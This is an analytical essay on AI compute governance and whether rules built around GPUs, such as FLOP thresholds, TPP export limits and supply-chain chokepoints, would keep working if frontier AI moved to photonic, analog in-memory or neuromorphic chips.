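# Whether compute governance would survive a shift away from GPU-based computing

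## What compute governance is and where it depends on the chip

Compute governance uses control over computing hardware, or information about that hardware, to govern how people develop and use artificial intelligence. "Compute" means computing power. Developers train an AI model by passing data through it and adjusting its weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. For the largest models, this takes tens of thousands of specialized chips working as one machine. Inference, or running the model with its weights fixed, takes far less compute per answer, but popular services produce so many answers that inference already took up most AI compute in 2024.

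Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set out the standard account of compute governance in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They start by contrasting chips with other inputs to AI. Anyone can copy data, an algorithm or a finished model at almost no cost, while a chip is a physical object that sits in one place and can do only a limited amount of work. Several of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, a leading AI developer. In a summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, some of the same group (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues) describe suspicion of bias for that reason as healthy.

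Policymakers wrote most compute governance rules with graphics processing units (GPUs) in mind. Engineers are also building chips that calculate with light, calculate inside memory, or imitate neurons. If frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) moved to such chips, some rules might stop working while others kept working, depending on how each rule relies on the chip.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

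*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) describes three ways governments can use compute: visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility is the ability to know who is developing and using compute-intensive AI, and how. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places additional requirements on models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. Heim and colleagues counted three or four models above that threshold as of March 2024. Developers therefore have to know how much compute their training runs used, and regulators can use that figure to identify models that deserve a closer look. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above $10^{26}$ operations and large computing clusters, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

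Allocation means shifting AI capabilities among actors and projects by changing who has compute. The US National AI Research Resource pilot uses public money to give researchers computing power they could not otherwise afford, and Britain and the EU also fund public AI computing. Industry holds most AI compute, and Sastry and colleagues count the gap between industry and academia among the reasons computer science professors leave for companies.

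Enforcement is the ability to respond when someone breaks a rule or norm about AI. US export licensing is the best-known case. Under a rule in force since January 15, 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), the Commerce Department reviews applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to buyers in China and Macau case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions. Previously, it presumed that it would deny them. For example, shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company ships to US customers, and the buyer must screen its own customers so that prohibited parties do not get remote access. If an exporter fails a condition, the presumption of denial applies.

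The same licensing rule also determines who gets chips, so it could also be an example of allocation. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. For example, withholding compute from a rule-breaker is both allocation and enforcement.

### The kinds of accelerator

An AI accelerator is any chip designed or mainly used for AI work. The basic job of every accelerator is to multiply inputs by weights and add up the products, billions of times over. When the numbers are arranged in rows and columns, this is called matrix multiplication.

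GPUs were first designed to draw images, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on many points at once. Neural networks need the same kind of arithmetic, and researchers started the current era of AI when they began training networks on GPUs, around 2010 to 2012. A GPU is digital, meaning it represents each value with a fixed number of bits. It keeps a network's weights in memory beside the processor and has to fetch them before using them. NVIDIA's datasheet for the H100, the GPU usually used for comparison in the field, lists 80 gigabytes of memory, a transfer rate of 3.35 terabytes per second and a power draw of up to 700 watts. At that transfer rate, reading the full memory once takes about 24 milliseconds, and in many AI tasks moving data limits speed more than the arithmetic does.

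Custom digital chips, such as Google's tensor processing unit and Amazon's Trainium, drop the parts of a GPU that AI does not need and use the space for matrix arithmetic. They differ from GPUs in layout and software, but share the same manufacturing processes and the same kinds of digital circuits and number formats. Frontier developers already train on them. For this question, "new hardware" means hardware that computes differently from today's GPUs (photonic, analog, in-memory or neuromorphic), so custom digital chips do not count.

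Photonic accelerators do arithmetic with light. The brightness or phase of a beam encodes the input numbers, and the beam passes through optical elements whose settings represent the weights. When several beams land on one detector, their contributions add up. Electronic circuits at the edges convert digital numbers into light and the results back into digital numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a US export-control rule, defines optical computers in a way that fits these accelerators: they represent data with light, and their logic elements are based on directly coupled optical devices. Many ordinary data centers already send data between chips over optical links, but those links do no arithmetic, so the second condition excludes GPU clusters that use them.

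In-memory computing removes the fetching step by doing the arithmetic inside the memory array that stores the weights. In the common analog version, each weight is the conductance of one memory cell, that is, how easily current passes through it. The cells sit where row wires cross column wires. The chip applies the inputs to the rows as voltages, and by Ohm's law the current through each cell is voltage times conductance. Currents that meet on a column wire add up, so column $j$ carries

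$$I_j = \sum_i G_{ij} V_i,$$

where $V_i$ is the voltage on row $i$ and $G_{ij}$ the conductance of the cell where row $i$ meets column $j$. That sum is one entry of a matrix product, and all the columns deliver theirs at the same moment. "Analog" means that a continuous physical quantity, here a current, stands for the number. Its precision depends on noise, on drift in the cells and on the converters at the edge of the array, whereas a digital format fixes precision in advance. Most photonic designs are analog too. Some in-memory chips are digital and avoid the problem, at a cost in density.

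Neuromorphic hardware is modeled on the brain. It places memory next to computation in many small units, which often run only when a signal arrives, so idle units use little power. Intel's research chip Loihi is one example. The Bureau of Industry and Security's export rule covers "neural computers", which it defines as devices that mimic neurons and whose hardware can change the weights and number of their connections based on past data. This definition seems narrower than what engineers mean by "neuromorphic", since a brain-inspired chip that only runs fixed weights might not qualify.

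The comparison excludes quantum computers because nobody has shown that they could perform the volume of matrix arithmetic that frontier training requires.

### FLOP and TPP

Compute rules rely on two easily confused measures. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as one multiplication or addition of numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Total FLOP measures how much computation went into a model, and FLOP per second measures how fast a chip can compute. Legal texts often use just "operations", a term Sastry and colleagues also prefer because training has been moving toward shorter and simpler number formats.

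An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its peak. At that speed, ten thousand of them would pass the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations in about twelve days. In practice they would take longer, because real training runs reach only part of the peak speed.

Total processing performance, or TPP, is the US export-control measure of a chip's speed:

$$\text{TPP} = (\text{operations per second, in trillions}) \times (\text{bit length of the operation}).$$

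For the H100 this gives $989 \times 16 \approx 15{,}800$. The formula includes bit length because a chip can usually do twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long. At 8 bits the H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second, and $1{,}979 \times 8$ is also about 15,800, so a manufacturer cannot raise the chip's rating just by quoting its speed on shorter numbers.

NVIDIA's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100 in the 16-bit format, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips weights that equal zero. TPP uses the dense rate, which is half as high. The January 2026 licensing rule in the Federal Register allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, qualifies with a TPP of 15,800. An analyst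 who used the sparse rate would get about 31,700 and wrongly rule it out.

Under the US regulations that CustomsMobile reproduces, exporters also add up the TPP of every integrated circuit in an item. A November 2026 US rule on remote access sets a limit of 12 million aggregate TPP, which equals about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A related unit, the H100-equivalent, expresses computing capacity as the number of H100s that would supply it.

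### The four properties, and what each one rests on

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain. Each depends on a different fact, and not all of these facts are about the chip.

Detectability is mostly a property of the data center. Frontier systems need so many chips in one place that the building, cooling plant and power connection are hard to overlook. Such a site can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and its builders have to obtain permits and an allocation of power. Sastry and colleagues use the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon's cloud business had announced. A server with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling.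 The chips, at 700 watts each, account for about 14 megawatts of that. Detectability depends on the chip because the number a developer needs and the power each one draws determine the size of the site. An owner could still hide a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, and an inspector who found the building would not know whether its machines were training a model or serving web pages.

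Compute is excludable because hardware is a physical good. Whoever holds a chip can cut its power or network connection, and while one user occupies the chip, nobody else can use the same computing time. Sastry and colleagues contrast this with the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Excludability does not depend on the chip being a GPU. In practice, data centers often hold the power to exclude, because most AI developers rent their chips and access them over a network. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate that rental market outside China.

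Quantifiability is the property that depends most directly on the chip. An inspector can count chips, and a laboratory can test each model's specifications: operations per second, memory size, memory bandwidth, and the speed of its links to other chips. Under the January 2026 rule, before a shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory with no financial stake in the deal must confirm the chip's TPP and bandwidth figures, which it may do on a sample that it picks from the batch. This procedure works because the parties agree on what one operation is and how many bits it handles. A count of chips is also of little use unless the chips are alike or a common unit converts one kind into another. GPUs have met both conditions, since one company designs most of them and TPP provides a common unit for the rest. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 rule also covers analog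 and hybrid computers, but only if they contain a chip that meets its performance limit, so someone still has to quantify the chip's performance.

The EU's threshold is based on the total compute used to train a model. A regulator needs that figure to decide which models a rule covers, whereas the rating of a chip or cluster shows what its owner could train.

The concentration of the supply chain is a commercial fact about the industry, which Sastry and colleagues trace step by step. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-center GPUs. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. In 2020 it held about 90 percent of contract manufacturing at the finest scales, and Samsung had the rest. TSMC depends on machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which took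 decades and billions of dollars to develop. A step with so few suppliers is a chokepoint, because whoever controls the suppliers controls the product, and newcomers cannot add capacity quickly. Concentration also strengthens the other three properties, since a regulator who wants to count chips or keep them from a buyer has only a few firms to deal with. The GPU figures cover one product line, while the manufacturing figures cover any chip made in the most advanced factories. All of the figures date from 2024 or earlier, and Sastry and colleagues caution that the structure of the supply chain could change.

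## The two positions and three cases to test them on

Researchers disagree about what a change of hardware would do to compute governance. One position, persistence, is that frontier developers will need huge amounts of computing whatever kind of chip supplies it, so governments will still be able to control AI through compute. The other, erosion, is that the rules depend on features of GPUs and the GPU industry, and that different chips would remove those features. Persistence rests mainly on a footnote from 2024. The argument for erosion is spread across several short papers and posts that make rather different claims.

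### The case for persistence

The footnote, number 128 in the paper by Sastry and colleagues, is attached to a sentence conceding to the other side that compute becomes "somewhat less governable" as developers can reach a given level of performance each year with less, cheaper and more decentralized compute. The footnote itself is about dramatically better hardware. The argument below draws on both the footnote and the main text around it.

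1. Semiconductors have powered computing for decades and will probably go on doing so.
2. The alternatives face serious obstacles. Quantum computers are distant and suit AI training poorly. Neuromorphic chips are mainly useful for inference and, in the short term, probably still need the silicon supply chain. Optical computing is "mostly speculative".
3. Even if new hardware improves efficiency, it "would not eliminate the need for computational power to develop AI systems".
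4. As long as larger training runs keep producing better models, the most capable models will come from the few developers with the most compute, and regulators can reach those developers through it.

Step 3 is close to true by definition, since a photonic cluster that trains a model is also supplying computing power. But the need for compute doesn't guarantee that it can be governed. Sastry and colleagues write that compute governance is more effective when a given capability takes a lot of compute, each unit of compute is expensive, and using a lot of it requires a large data center. A new kind of chip could make each unit cheap and the data center small without changing the amount of compute needed. The footnote contains no argument against that possibility. Sastry and colleagues cautiously write there that new hardware "might not necessarily alter" the role of compute governance, and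 in their conclusion they expect hardware and software progress to weaken many of the mechanisms over time.

The judgments in step 2 date from February 2024 and need checking against newer work. Optical computing has advanced since then, but not very far. *Noise in analog programmable-photonic computation* (2026) cites a 2025 paper in *Nature* on a large-scale integrated photonic accelerator, so such devices exist. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (2025) still places photonic analog processors at an earlier stage than electronic analog ones, which can already perform real-world tasks as complete systems. Chen, Puri and colleagues (2026) list analog, photonic and neuromorphic chips as "emerging" platforms. "Speculative" no longer fits photonic chips as devices, though it may still fit the idea of training a frontier model on them. The footnote also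 omits analog in-memory chips, which belong to the more advanced electronic group.

The evidence so far better supports the view that neuromorphic chips are mainly for inference. Even the strongest evidence from critics of compute thresholds comes from inference.

### The case for erosion

The erosion argument starts with measurement. A regulator cannot directly see how capable or dangerous a model is, so the law uses the number of operations as a stand-in. This works while developers use similar hardware. On different hardware, the same number of operations might correspond to a different level of capability, or people might disagree about what to count, and the rule would then miss systems it should cover. Some writers add that governments can impose requirements on chips only while a few companies make them.

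*The Looming Regulatory Gap* (Waggoner, 2024), a project for a course on AI governance, gives a short version of the measurement argument: more efficient GPUs, neuromorphic chips and quantum computers could let developers train larger models with the same or less money and energy, so rules based only on compute or cost will soon be obsolete or insufficient. But cheaper operations weaken only the rules based on cost. Suppose one rule covers training runs that cost more than \$100 million and another covers runs of more than $10^{25}$ operations. If new hardware makes each operation ten times cheaper, a run that used to cost \$100 million costs \$10 million and escapes the cost rule. The compute rule still covers it, because the number of operations has not changed. The compute rule will also cover more developers than before, since more of them can afford to cross the threshold, which may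 burden regulators but does not leave a gap. A compute rule would miss a dangerous model only if the new hardware changed how many operations the model needs or made operations hard to count.

Shafiq and Biewer (2026), in *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, argue that operations are already becoming hard to compare. For example, FuriosaAI's accelerator uses a larger building block than ordinary matrix multiplication, and they contend that one of its operations does more computation per unit of data than one on a GPU. Their example about memory is easier to check. US export rules look at a chip's total processing performance and at the bandwidth of its DRAM, the separate memory chips beside the processor. Groq, a chip designer, builds the memory into the processor itself. Its chip moves data at 150 terabytes per second but has no DRAM bandwidth, the kind that GPU trackers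 count, so a limit on DRAM bandwidth cannot bind it. Groq's chip is an ordinary digital one, but the same limit would also fail to bind an in-memory chip, for the same reason. The limit on processing performance would still apply, if someone can measure that performance.

### From small, efficient chips to frontier risk

The most developed version of the argument concerns neuromorphic hardware. In *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) look at chips for spiking neural networks, whose units exchange brief pulses and compute only when a pulse arrives. They argue that regulation assumes more FLOP means more capability and risk, but these chips do their tasks with very few FLOP, so thresholds are "inapplicable" to them. They also object that some of these chips change their own weights during use, which makes it hard for an auditor to inspect a fixed model.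 They add that if a system never stops learning, the law cannot easily separate its training data from the data it processes in use.

Kashif and colleagues take their evidence on language models from tests of IBM's brain-inspired chip NorthPole. Sixteen NorthPole cards, each drawing 42 watts, ran a model with 3 billion parameters and produced 28,356 tokens (word fragments) per second. One H100 running the same model produced 406 tokens per second. Based on the H100's rated power of 700 watts, NorthPole was about 73 times as energy-efficient. Kashif and colleagues conclude that FLOP-based rules cannot capture gains of this kind.

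That is true, but it does not mean the rules would miss a dangerous model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) explains that the thresholds count training compute. NorthPole only ran an already trained model, and running a model more efficiently does not reduce the compute used to train it. Kashif and colleagues obscure this point when they describe the regulatory measure as operations per second, which is a chip's speed.

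The model was also far too small for these rules. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token of training text. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens would need

$$6 \times (3 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{13} = 1.8 \times 10^{23}$$

operations, less than a fiftieth of the EU's threshold. A much larger model would need a great many of these cards. Each holds 192 megabytes, so storing a trillion parameters at 4 bits each would take about 2,600 of them. An inspector could still count that.

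The comparison also overstates NorthPole's advantage. Its cards worked on 28 requests at once, while the H100 worked on one, a setting that gives the fastest reply but leaves most of a GPU's capacity unused. When a GPU serves 28 users together, it can fetch the weights once for all of them. If its output rose 28-fold, the H100 would produce about 11,400 tokens per second, and NorthPole's advantage would fall from a factor of 73 to less than 3. The real gain would be somewhat smaller, so the true advantage lies between those figures. The workload was also countable. It was an ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models, using 4-bit whole numbers, and the number of multiplications per token can be calculated from the model's design.

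Part of the argument is correct. In a true spiking network, the amount of work depends on the input, so a FLOP count may have no agreed value. If the network also learns all the time, there is no natural point at which to stop counting its training compute. If frontier AI moved to such hardware, a threshold of $10^{25}$ operations would need a new definition. But the uses that Kashif and colleagues describe are wearable health monitors, medical devices and vehicles, and their other energy figures come from recognizing handwritten digits. These systems may well need regulation, since a medical device that rewrites itself is hard to certify, but compute thresholds were never the right tool for that. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from compute governance entirely.

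### Leverage over manufacturers

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, makes the argument about leverage. He rates the readiness of twenty hardware-based ways to monitor, verify or enforce AI rules, from ones governments could use now to ones that exist only as ideas. The ones a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips, are among the least mature and would take years to develop and deploy. Governments can insist on such features only while a few manufacturers dominate, and Ansari thinks that period is ending because China is building its own chip industry, better algorithms need less compute, and developers are learning to spread training across many sites.

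None of those reasons involves a new kind of chip, and Ansari acknowledges that he does not systematically cover neuromorphic, quantum or optical hardware. His argument would hold even if the world used GPUs forever, and it cannot show that photonic or analog chips would make compute governance harder. They would if new firms could make them in ordinary factories, but they would make little difference if they came from the same few plants as GPUs.

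Rager and Webster imagined a much more extreme version around the end of 2022. They described networks of tiny wires that assemble themselves when someone puts a drop of liquid containing the wires on a surface. Making these networks wouldn't require the clean rooms and precise printing that GPUs do. If companies sold kits for making them, first to researchers and then to hobbyists, governments would find AI development much harder to monitor. Rager and Webster acknowledged that nobody could yet control how the wires rearranged themselves, and they expected a conventional digital machine to do the training, with the wire network only running the trained model.

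### The earlier worry about ordinary processors

Compute governance faced a similar concern around 2022, when the question was whether central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in every laptop and server, could replace GPUs for AI training. The claim that they could came from Anshumali Shrivastava's laboratory at Rice University, which had published a method called SLIDE in 2019. Many units in a neural network are inactive for any one input, but standard training does the arithmetic for all of them, which suits GPUs. SLIDE uses hashing, which groups similar items, to predict which units will respond, and then computes and updates only those. This takes much less arithmetic, so a CPU can compete with a GPU.

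On a task with about 670,000 possible product labels, a 44-core CPU trained a network 3.5 times as fast as Nvidia's V100, a leading GPU at the time. Working with Intel, Shrivastava and colleagues increased the advantage to as much as seven times. They also founded a company, ThirdAI, which announced that it had trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on CPUs.

If the result had held in general, it would have badly weakened compute governance. CPUs have a far larger second-hand market than AI chips, and many existing supercomputers run on them. Governments could have pressured Intel and AMD, the main designers, but not the owners of all the CPUs already sold.

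Frontier developers did not switch. SLIDE's advantage depended on networks in which few units respond to each input, and many networks don't work that way. Its hashing also had to suit the type of data, and nobody had shown that the method would scale to the largest training runs. Shafiq and Biewer's list of rivals to the GPU in 2026 includes chips with built-in memory, wafer-sized chips and chips with a single model wired into them, but no CPUs. They expect GPU-based designs to remain dominant until 2028. Developers did adopt the idea of using only part of a network at a time in mixture-of-experts models, but they run those models on GPUs.

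SLIDE really was faster than one GPU on one kind of task, but its speedup did not carry over to frontier training. That is a reason to be careful with results like NorthPole's, although a single episode cannot settle what will happen with photonic or analog chips, which differ from GPUs much more than a CPU does.

### Two pairs of questions

The two sides often seem to contradict each other when they are answering different questions. One difference is whether they have in mind a fixed level of capability or the moving frontier. Suppose a developer spends $B$ dollars on hardware that performs $e$ operations per dollar. Its training run then has $C = eB$ operations. If some dangerous capability takes $C^*$ operations, the budget needed to reach it is

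$$B^* = \frac{C^*}{e}.$$

When new hardware makes $e$ ten times larger, $B^*$ falls to a tenth and many more developers can afford the capability. That is the erosion argument, and it is correct. But if two developers buy the same hardware, the ratio of their training runs is

$$\frac{C_1}{C_2} = \frac{eB_1}{eB_2} = \frac{B_1}{B_2},$$

and $e$ drops out. The richest developers stay as far ahead as before, which is what the persistence argument needs. This assumes that extra compute keeps improving models and that everyone can buy the new hardware. A chip from a new supplier outside the reach of export controls would break the second assumption.

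Lennart Heim accepts both halves of this in his interview with the podcast *80,000 Hours*, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*. The podcast's summary suggests that a home computer might be able to train dangerous models within a decade or two, so compute governance may work only for a short time. Heim is somewhat optimistic because the best-resourced developers should have better models than everyone else and could use them for defense. How much this helps depends on the danger. If a fixed level of capability is enough to help someone design a pathogen, a model at that level does not become harmless because a better one exists elsewhere. Sastry and colleagues likewise conclude that society will have to use governable compute to prepare defenses against threats from compute it cannot govern.

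Waggoner and Kashif and colleagues criticize particular measures in today's rules, above all FLOP thresholds, while the footnote defends the general idea of governing AI through computing power. Both could be right, since a threshold could fail while a rule on large data centers kept working. A similar problem has come up without any change of hardware. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that developers are getting more capability from computation at the time of use, which undermines rules aimed at the scale of initial training. It looks for new ways to regulate rather than giving up.

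### The three cases

Which position is right depends on what the new hardware can do, how much power it saves and who makes it, so three hypothetical cases specify these details. "Facility power" means all the power a site draws from the grid for a frontier training run, relative to what GPUs would need for the same run. A fab is a chip factory, and leading-edge fabs are the few that can make the most advanced chips.

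| Case | What the new hardware does | Facility power for training | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference-only | Runs models cheaply, while GPU-like chips still compute the weight updates | Unchanged | Not specified; training still needs GPU-like chips |
| Tenfold | Trains frontier models | One tenth | Leading-edge fabs |
| Hundredfold | Trains frontier models | One hundredth | Older fabs and new firms |

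The cases are thought experiments, not forecasts, and have no probabilities attached. The inference-only case extends the footnote's view of neuromorphic chips to new hardware generally. The tenfold case shrinks the site but keeps today's most important manufacturing chokepoint, so it shows how much governance depends on energy use alone. In the hundredfold case, the site shrinks much further and the familiar suppliers are also no longer a chokepoint. If a rule fails there, an analyst should ask which of the two changes caused the failure, since a very efficient chip could also come from a leading-edge fab.

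For each case, an analyst would need to answer these questions:

- Can the new hardware compute weight updates at frontier scale, or only run finished models?
- How much smaller would a frontier data center become, and would developers use the savings to train larger models?
- Could inspectors still find the site by its power use, heat and buildings? If not, what could take the place of those signals, as inspectors had to work out when uranium enrichment became harder to detect?
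- Which suppliers could governments still control, and where would new chokepoints appear?
- Would today's GPU and networking companies end up owning the new hardware?
- Could the new chips support licensing, location checks and attestation, in which a chip provides a signed statement of what it is or what it is running?
- Which rules for sites, cloud services and models would apply whatever the chip?
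- Could regulators update the remaining rules before the new hardware became common?

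## Whether new hardware can train frontier models or only run them

The sixteen NorthPole cards that ran a 3-billion-parameter model could not have trained it, because they have too little memory. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 1.5 gigabytes, and the cards hold about 3. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per weight, to store copies of the weight at two precisions, its latest correction, and two running averages that the training algorithm uses. For 3 billion weights, that is 48 gigabytes. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (2025) describes a 288-card rack with 55 gigabytes of memory, barely enough to store these values for one 3-billion-parameter model. The same rack can run 18 copies of the model at once, with a millisecond between tokens.

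NorthPole is a digital chip with memory next to its arithmetic units, although Peddie's *Is a paradigm change needed to realize AGI?* lists it as analog. Analog and photonic chips have the same memory problem in training, along with several others.

### One training step

A training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of text. Each layer multiplies its input $x$ by its weight matrix $W$ and then applies a nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. (Without such functions, a stack of layers could do no more than a single multiplication.) The software then compares the model's prediction with the real next token and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the prediction was.

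In the backward pass, the error travels from the last layer to the first. Each layer multiplies the error $\delta$ at its output by the same weights, with rows and columns swapped, and by the slope of the nonlinear function. Finally comes the weight update. The software computes the gradient, which tells it how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. For a batch of $B$ tokens, the three large multiplications are

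$$W x_b, \qquad W^{\mathsf T}\delta_b, \qquad G = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\delta_b\, x_b^{\mathsf T}.$$

Training uses matrix multiplications for the forward pass, for the gradients of the activations and for the gradients of the weights. Each of the three takes about two operations per weight per token, a multiplication and an addition, which gives the rule of thumb of six. Inference needs only the forward pass.

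An in-memory array can use voltages and currents to do the first multiplication, of inputs by weights in the forward pass. It can also do the second, of errors by the same weights in the backward pass, if the chip can apply voltages to the columns and read currents from the rows. The third, which calculates the weight updates, doesn't use the stored weights. It combines each layer's input with its error, so the hardware must store every layer's input until the backward pass reaches that layer. For a batch of a million tokens, a model with 100 layers, each 10,000 numbers wide, has to keep $10^{12}$ of these inputs, called activations, which take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits each. Developers can save memory by recomputing some activations, but this requires more arithmetic. An array full of weights has no room for activations, and light passes through a photonic chip too quickly to store them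 for long. Both kinds of hardware therefore need ordinary digital memory and converters that turn every analog result into bits.

### Small updates and coarse weights

Updating the weights is the hardest part of training for analog memory. Suppose a cell stores a weight between −1 and 1 at 6 bits. It has 64 levels with 63 gaps between them, so the smallest possible change is $2/63 \approx 0.032$. If the training algorithm computes an update of 0.0001, the chip must either skip it or overshoot it about 300-fold. To use updates this small, the chip has to add them up in digital memory and write to the cell only when the total reaches 0.032, which takes about 317 updates in the same direction. An 8-bit cell would need 78 updates, and a 4-bit cell about 1,330. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in-memory training usually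 needs at least 8 bits to match digital training, while many promising devices offer about 4. The paper proposes using several arrays for the same weights, with each array trained to correct the errors left by the ones before it. This method beat earlier analog methods on standard image-classification tests.

Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Analog Training Scale*, use the digital buffer. If $H_k$ is what the buffer holds for one weight after step $k$, and $\Delta W_k$ is the change the algorithm asks for, the number of electrical pulses the chip sends to the cell is

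$$N_k = \operatorname{trunc}\!\left(\frac{H_k + \Delta W_k}{q}\right), \qquad H_{k+1} = H_k + \Delta W_k - q N_k,$$

where $q$ is the change one pulse makes (0.032 in the example) and "trunc" drops the fraction. The chip does not check whether each pulse had the intended effect, since checking takes time and energy. The next forward pass uses whatever weights the cells really hold, so later updates can make up for moderate errors.

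The buffer brings back some of the memory traffic that in-memory computing was supposed to remove, because the chip has to read and rewrite a precise number for every weight. But it does this once per batch rather than once per token.

A chip can avoid the buffer by pulsing rows and columns together, so that each cell does its own part of the third multiplication and changes its conductance on the spot. But memory cells wear out with writing. Updating after every token of a 10-trillion-token run would take $10^{13}$ rounds of writing, against a million if the chip writes once per batch of 10 million tokens. Wu and colleagues' second objection is about precision. A gradient is often the small sum of large numbers that nearly cancel. In their example, +10.0 and −9.9 add up to 0.1, so a small rounding error in either number can swamp the result. When they trained a small model digitally, it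 did almost as well with 8-bit weights or 8-bit activations as with 16 bits, but training failed badly with 8-bit gradients.

They therefore run the forward and backward multiplications on analog arrays and compute the gradient digitally. In simulation, this design trained language models from scratch with 6.8 million to 123.6 million parameters, whereas most earlier studies of analog training stopped at a few million. With the older method they started from, the loss on these models stayed around 10.8, about what a model would get by guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens. On the largest model in that comparison, the new method reached a loss of 4.87, and ordinary digital training reached 4.55.

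That gap stayed about the same in larger models. Loss fell in proportion to $N^{-0.231}$ for analog training and $N^{-0.238}$ for digital, where $N$ is the number of parameters. At those rates, an analog model would need about a third more parameters to lower its loss from 4.87 to the digital model's 4.55. Because the experiment increased training text in step with model size, training the larger model would take about 1.8 times as many operations. If that held for frontier models, an analog developer would cross a compute threshold sooner than a digital developer training an equally good model, provided that someone could count the operations. These rates are based on five model sizes and one run of each, so extending them to a trillion parameters would be a guess.

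Wu and colleagues did all of this in simulation, not on an analog chip. The simulated memory cells behave like measured electrochemical ones, with 16-bit converters at the array's input and 9-bit converters at its output. They did not count the converters' energy use, which can be large, and they claim only that the method works, not that it saves power.

The energy savings are also limited. If the three multiplications use equal energy on a digital chip, and analog arrays did two of them using none, computing the gradient would still take as much energy as it does today. The energy for arithmetic would fall by a factor of three at most, unless the digital part became more efficient too.

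### Photonic chips

Some photonic devices can update their weights quickly. *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* (2024) describes one that can do so at 60 gigahertz, or 60 billion times per second. But photonic devices are large. The best-known recent ones come from the companies Lightelligence and Lightmatter, which both published processors in *Nature* on April 9, 2025, as Science News' *New computer chips do math with light* reported. According to Physics World, Lightmatter's has four cores, each measuring 14 by 25 millimeters and multiplying by a 128-by-128 matrix. Each core therefore holds 16,384 weights. A trillion weights would need about two hectares of these cores, so in practice the processor has to load its weights from electronic memory, block by block.

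Lightmatter has run models on its photonic processor, including the image classifier ResNet and the language model BERT. The processor performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light, or about 0.8 trillion operations per second per watt. An H100 performs about 1.4 trillion per second per watt at its rated peak, and that figure includes the power for its memory. The comparison is rough because the two 16-bit formats differ, but it shows no sign of a large energy saving yet. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* presents the processor as a look at what may come and says the problem to solve today is connecting chips to each other.

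Microsoft's analog optical computer has more potential but has so far run only small models. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a device with 16 tiny light sources, a panel whose pixels hold the weights, and 16 detectors. The signal loops through optics and analog electronics until it settles, and the computer converts only the final result to digital form. The device holds 256 weights at 9 bits each, or 4,096 if it processes them in batches. It classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and its answers matched those of a digital simulation for 99.8 percent of the images.

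In the 256-weight version, though, a digital layer with 12,544 weights first shrank each image to 16 numbers, so the optical part held about 2 percent of the weights. The team also trained the whole system digitally. They project that a future machine would perform 500 trillion operations per second per watt, more than 100 times their figure for leading GPUs.

A photonic processor can avoid losing small updates by keeping an exact digital copy of its weights and loading a rounded one. The backward pass is harder because it needs the slope of each nonlinear function at the input that function received in the forward pass, and optical hardware that computes a function doesn't automatically supply its slope. *Integrated photonic deep neural network with end-to-end on-chip backpropagation training* (Ashtiani, Idjadi and Kim, 2025) describes a Nokia Bell Labs chip that solves this with an optical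 attenuator and an amplifier. At low gain, the pair roughly passes positive signals and blocks negative ones. At high gain, its output jumps from zero to a constant, which is the slope of the low-gain function.

Ashtiani and colleagues, who published their work in *Nature* in 2026, believe their chip is the first photonic one to run both the forward and backward passes itself. It has 24 weights. After training on 50 points in a square, it could sort points by which corner they came from with up to 92.5 percent accuracy. A microcontroller stored the data and computed the last nonlinear function and the loss. The main benefit of training on the chip was reliability. No two devices on a chip are quite alike, so when the team trained the network on a computer and loaded the weights onto the chip, accuracy varied a lot between attempts. Training on the chip corrected for these differences. The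 team calls a large photonic processor that could compete with GPUs "a distant goal".

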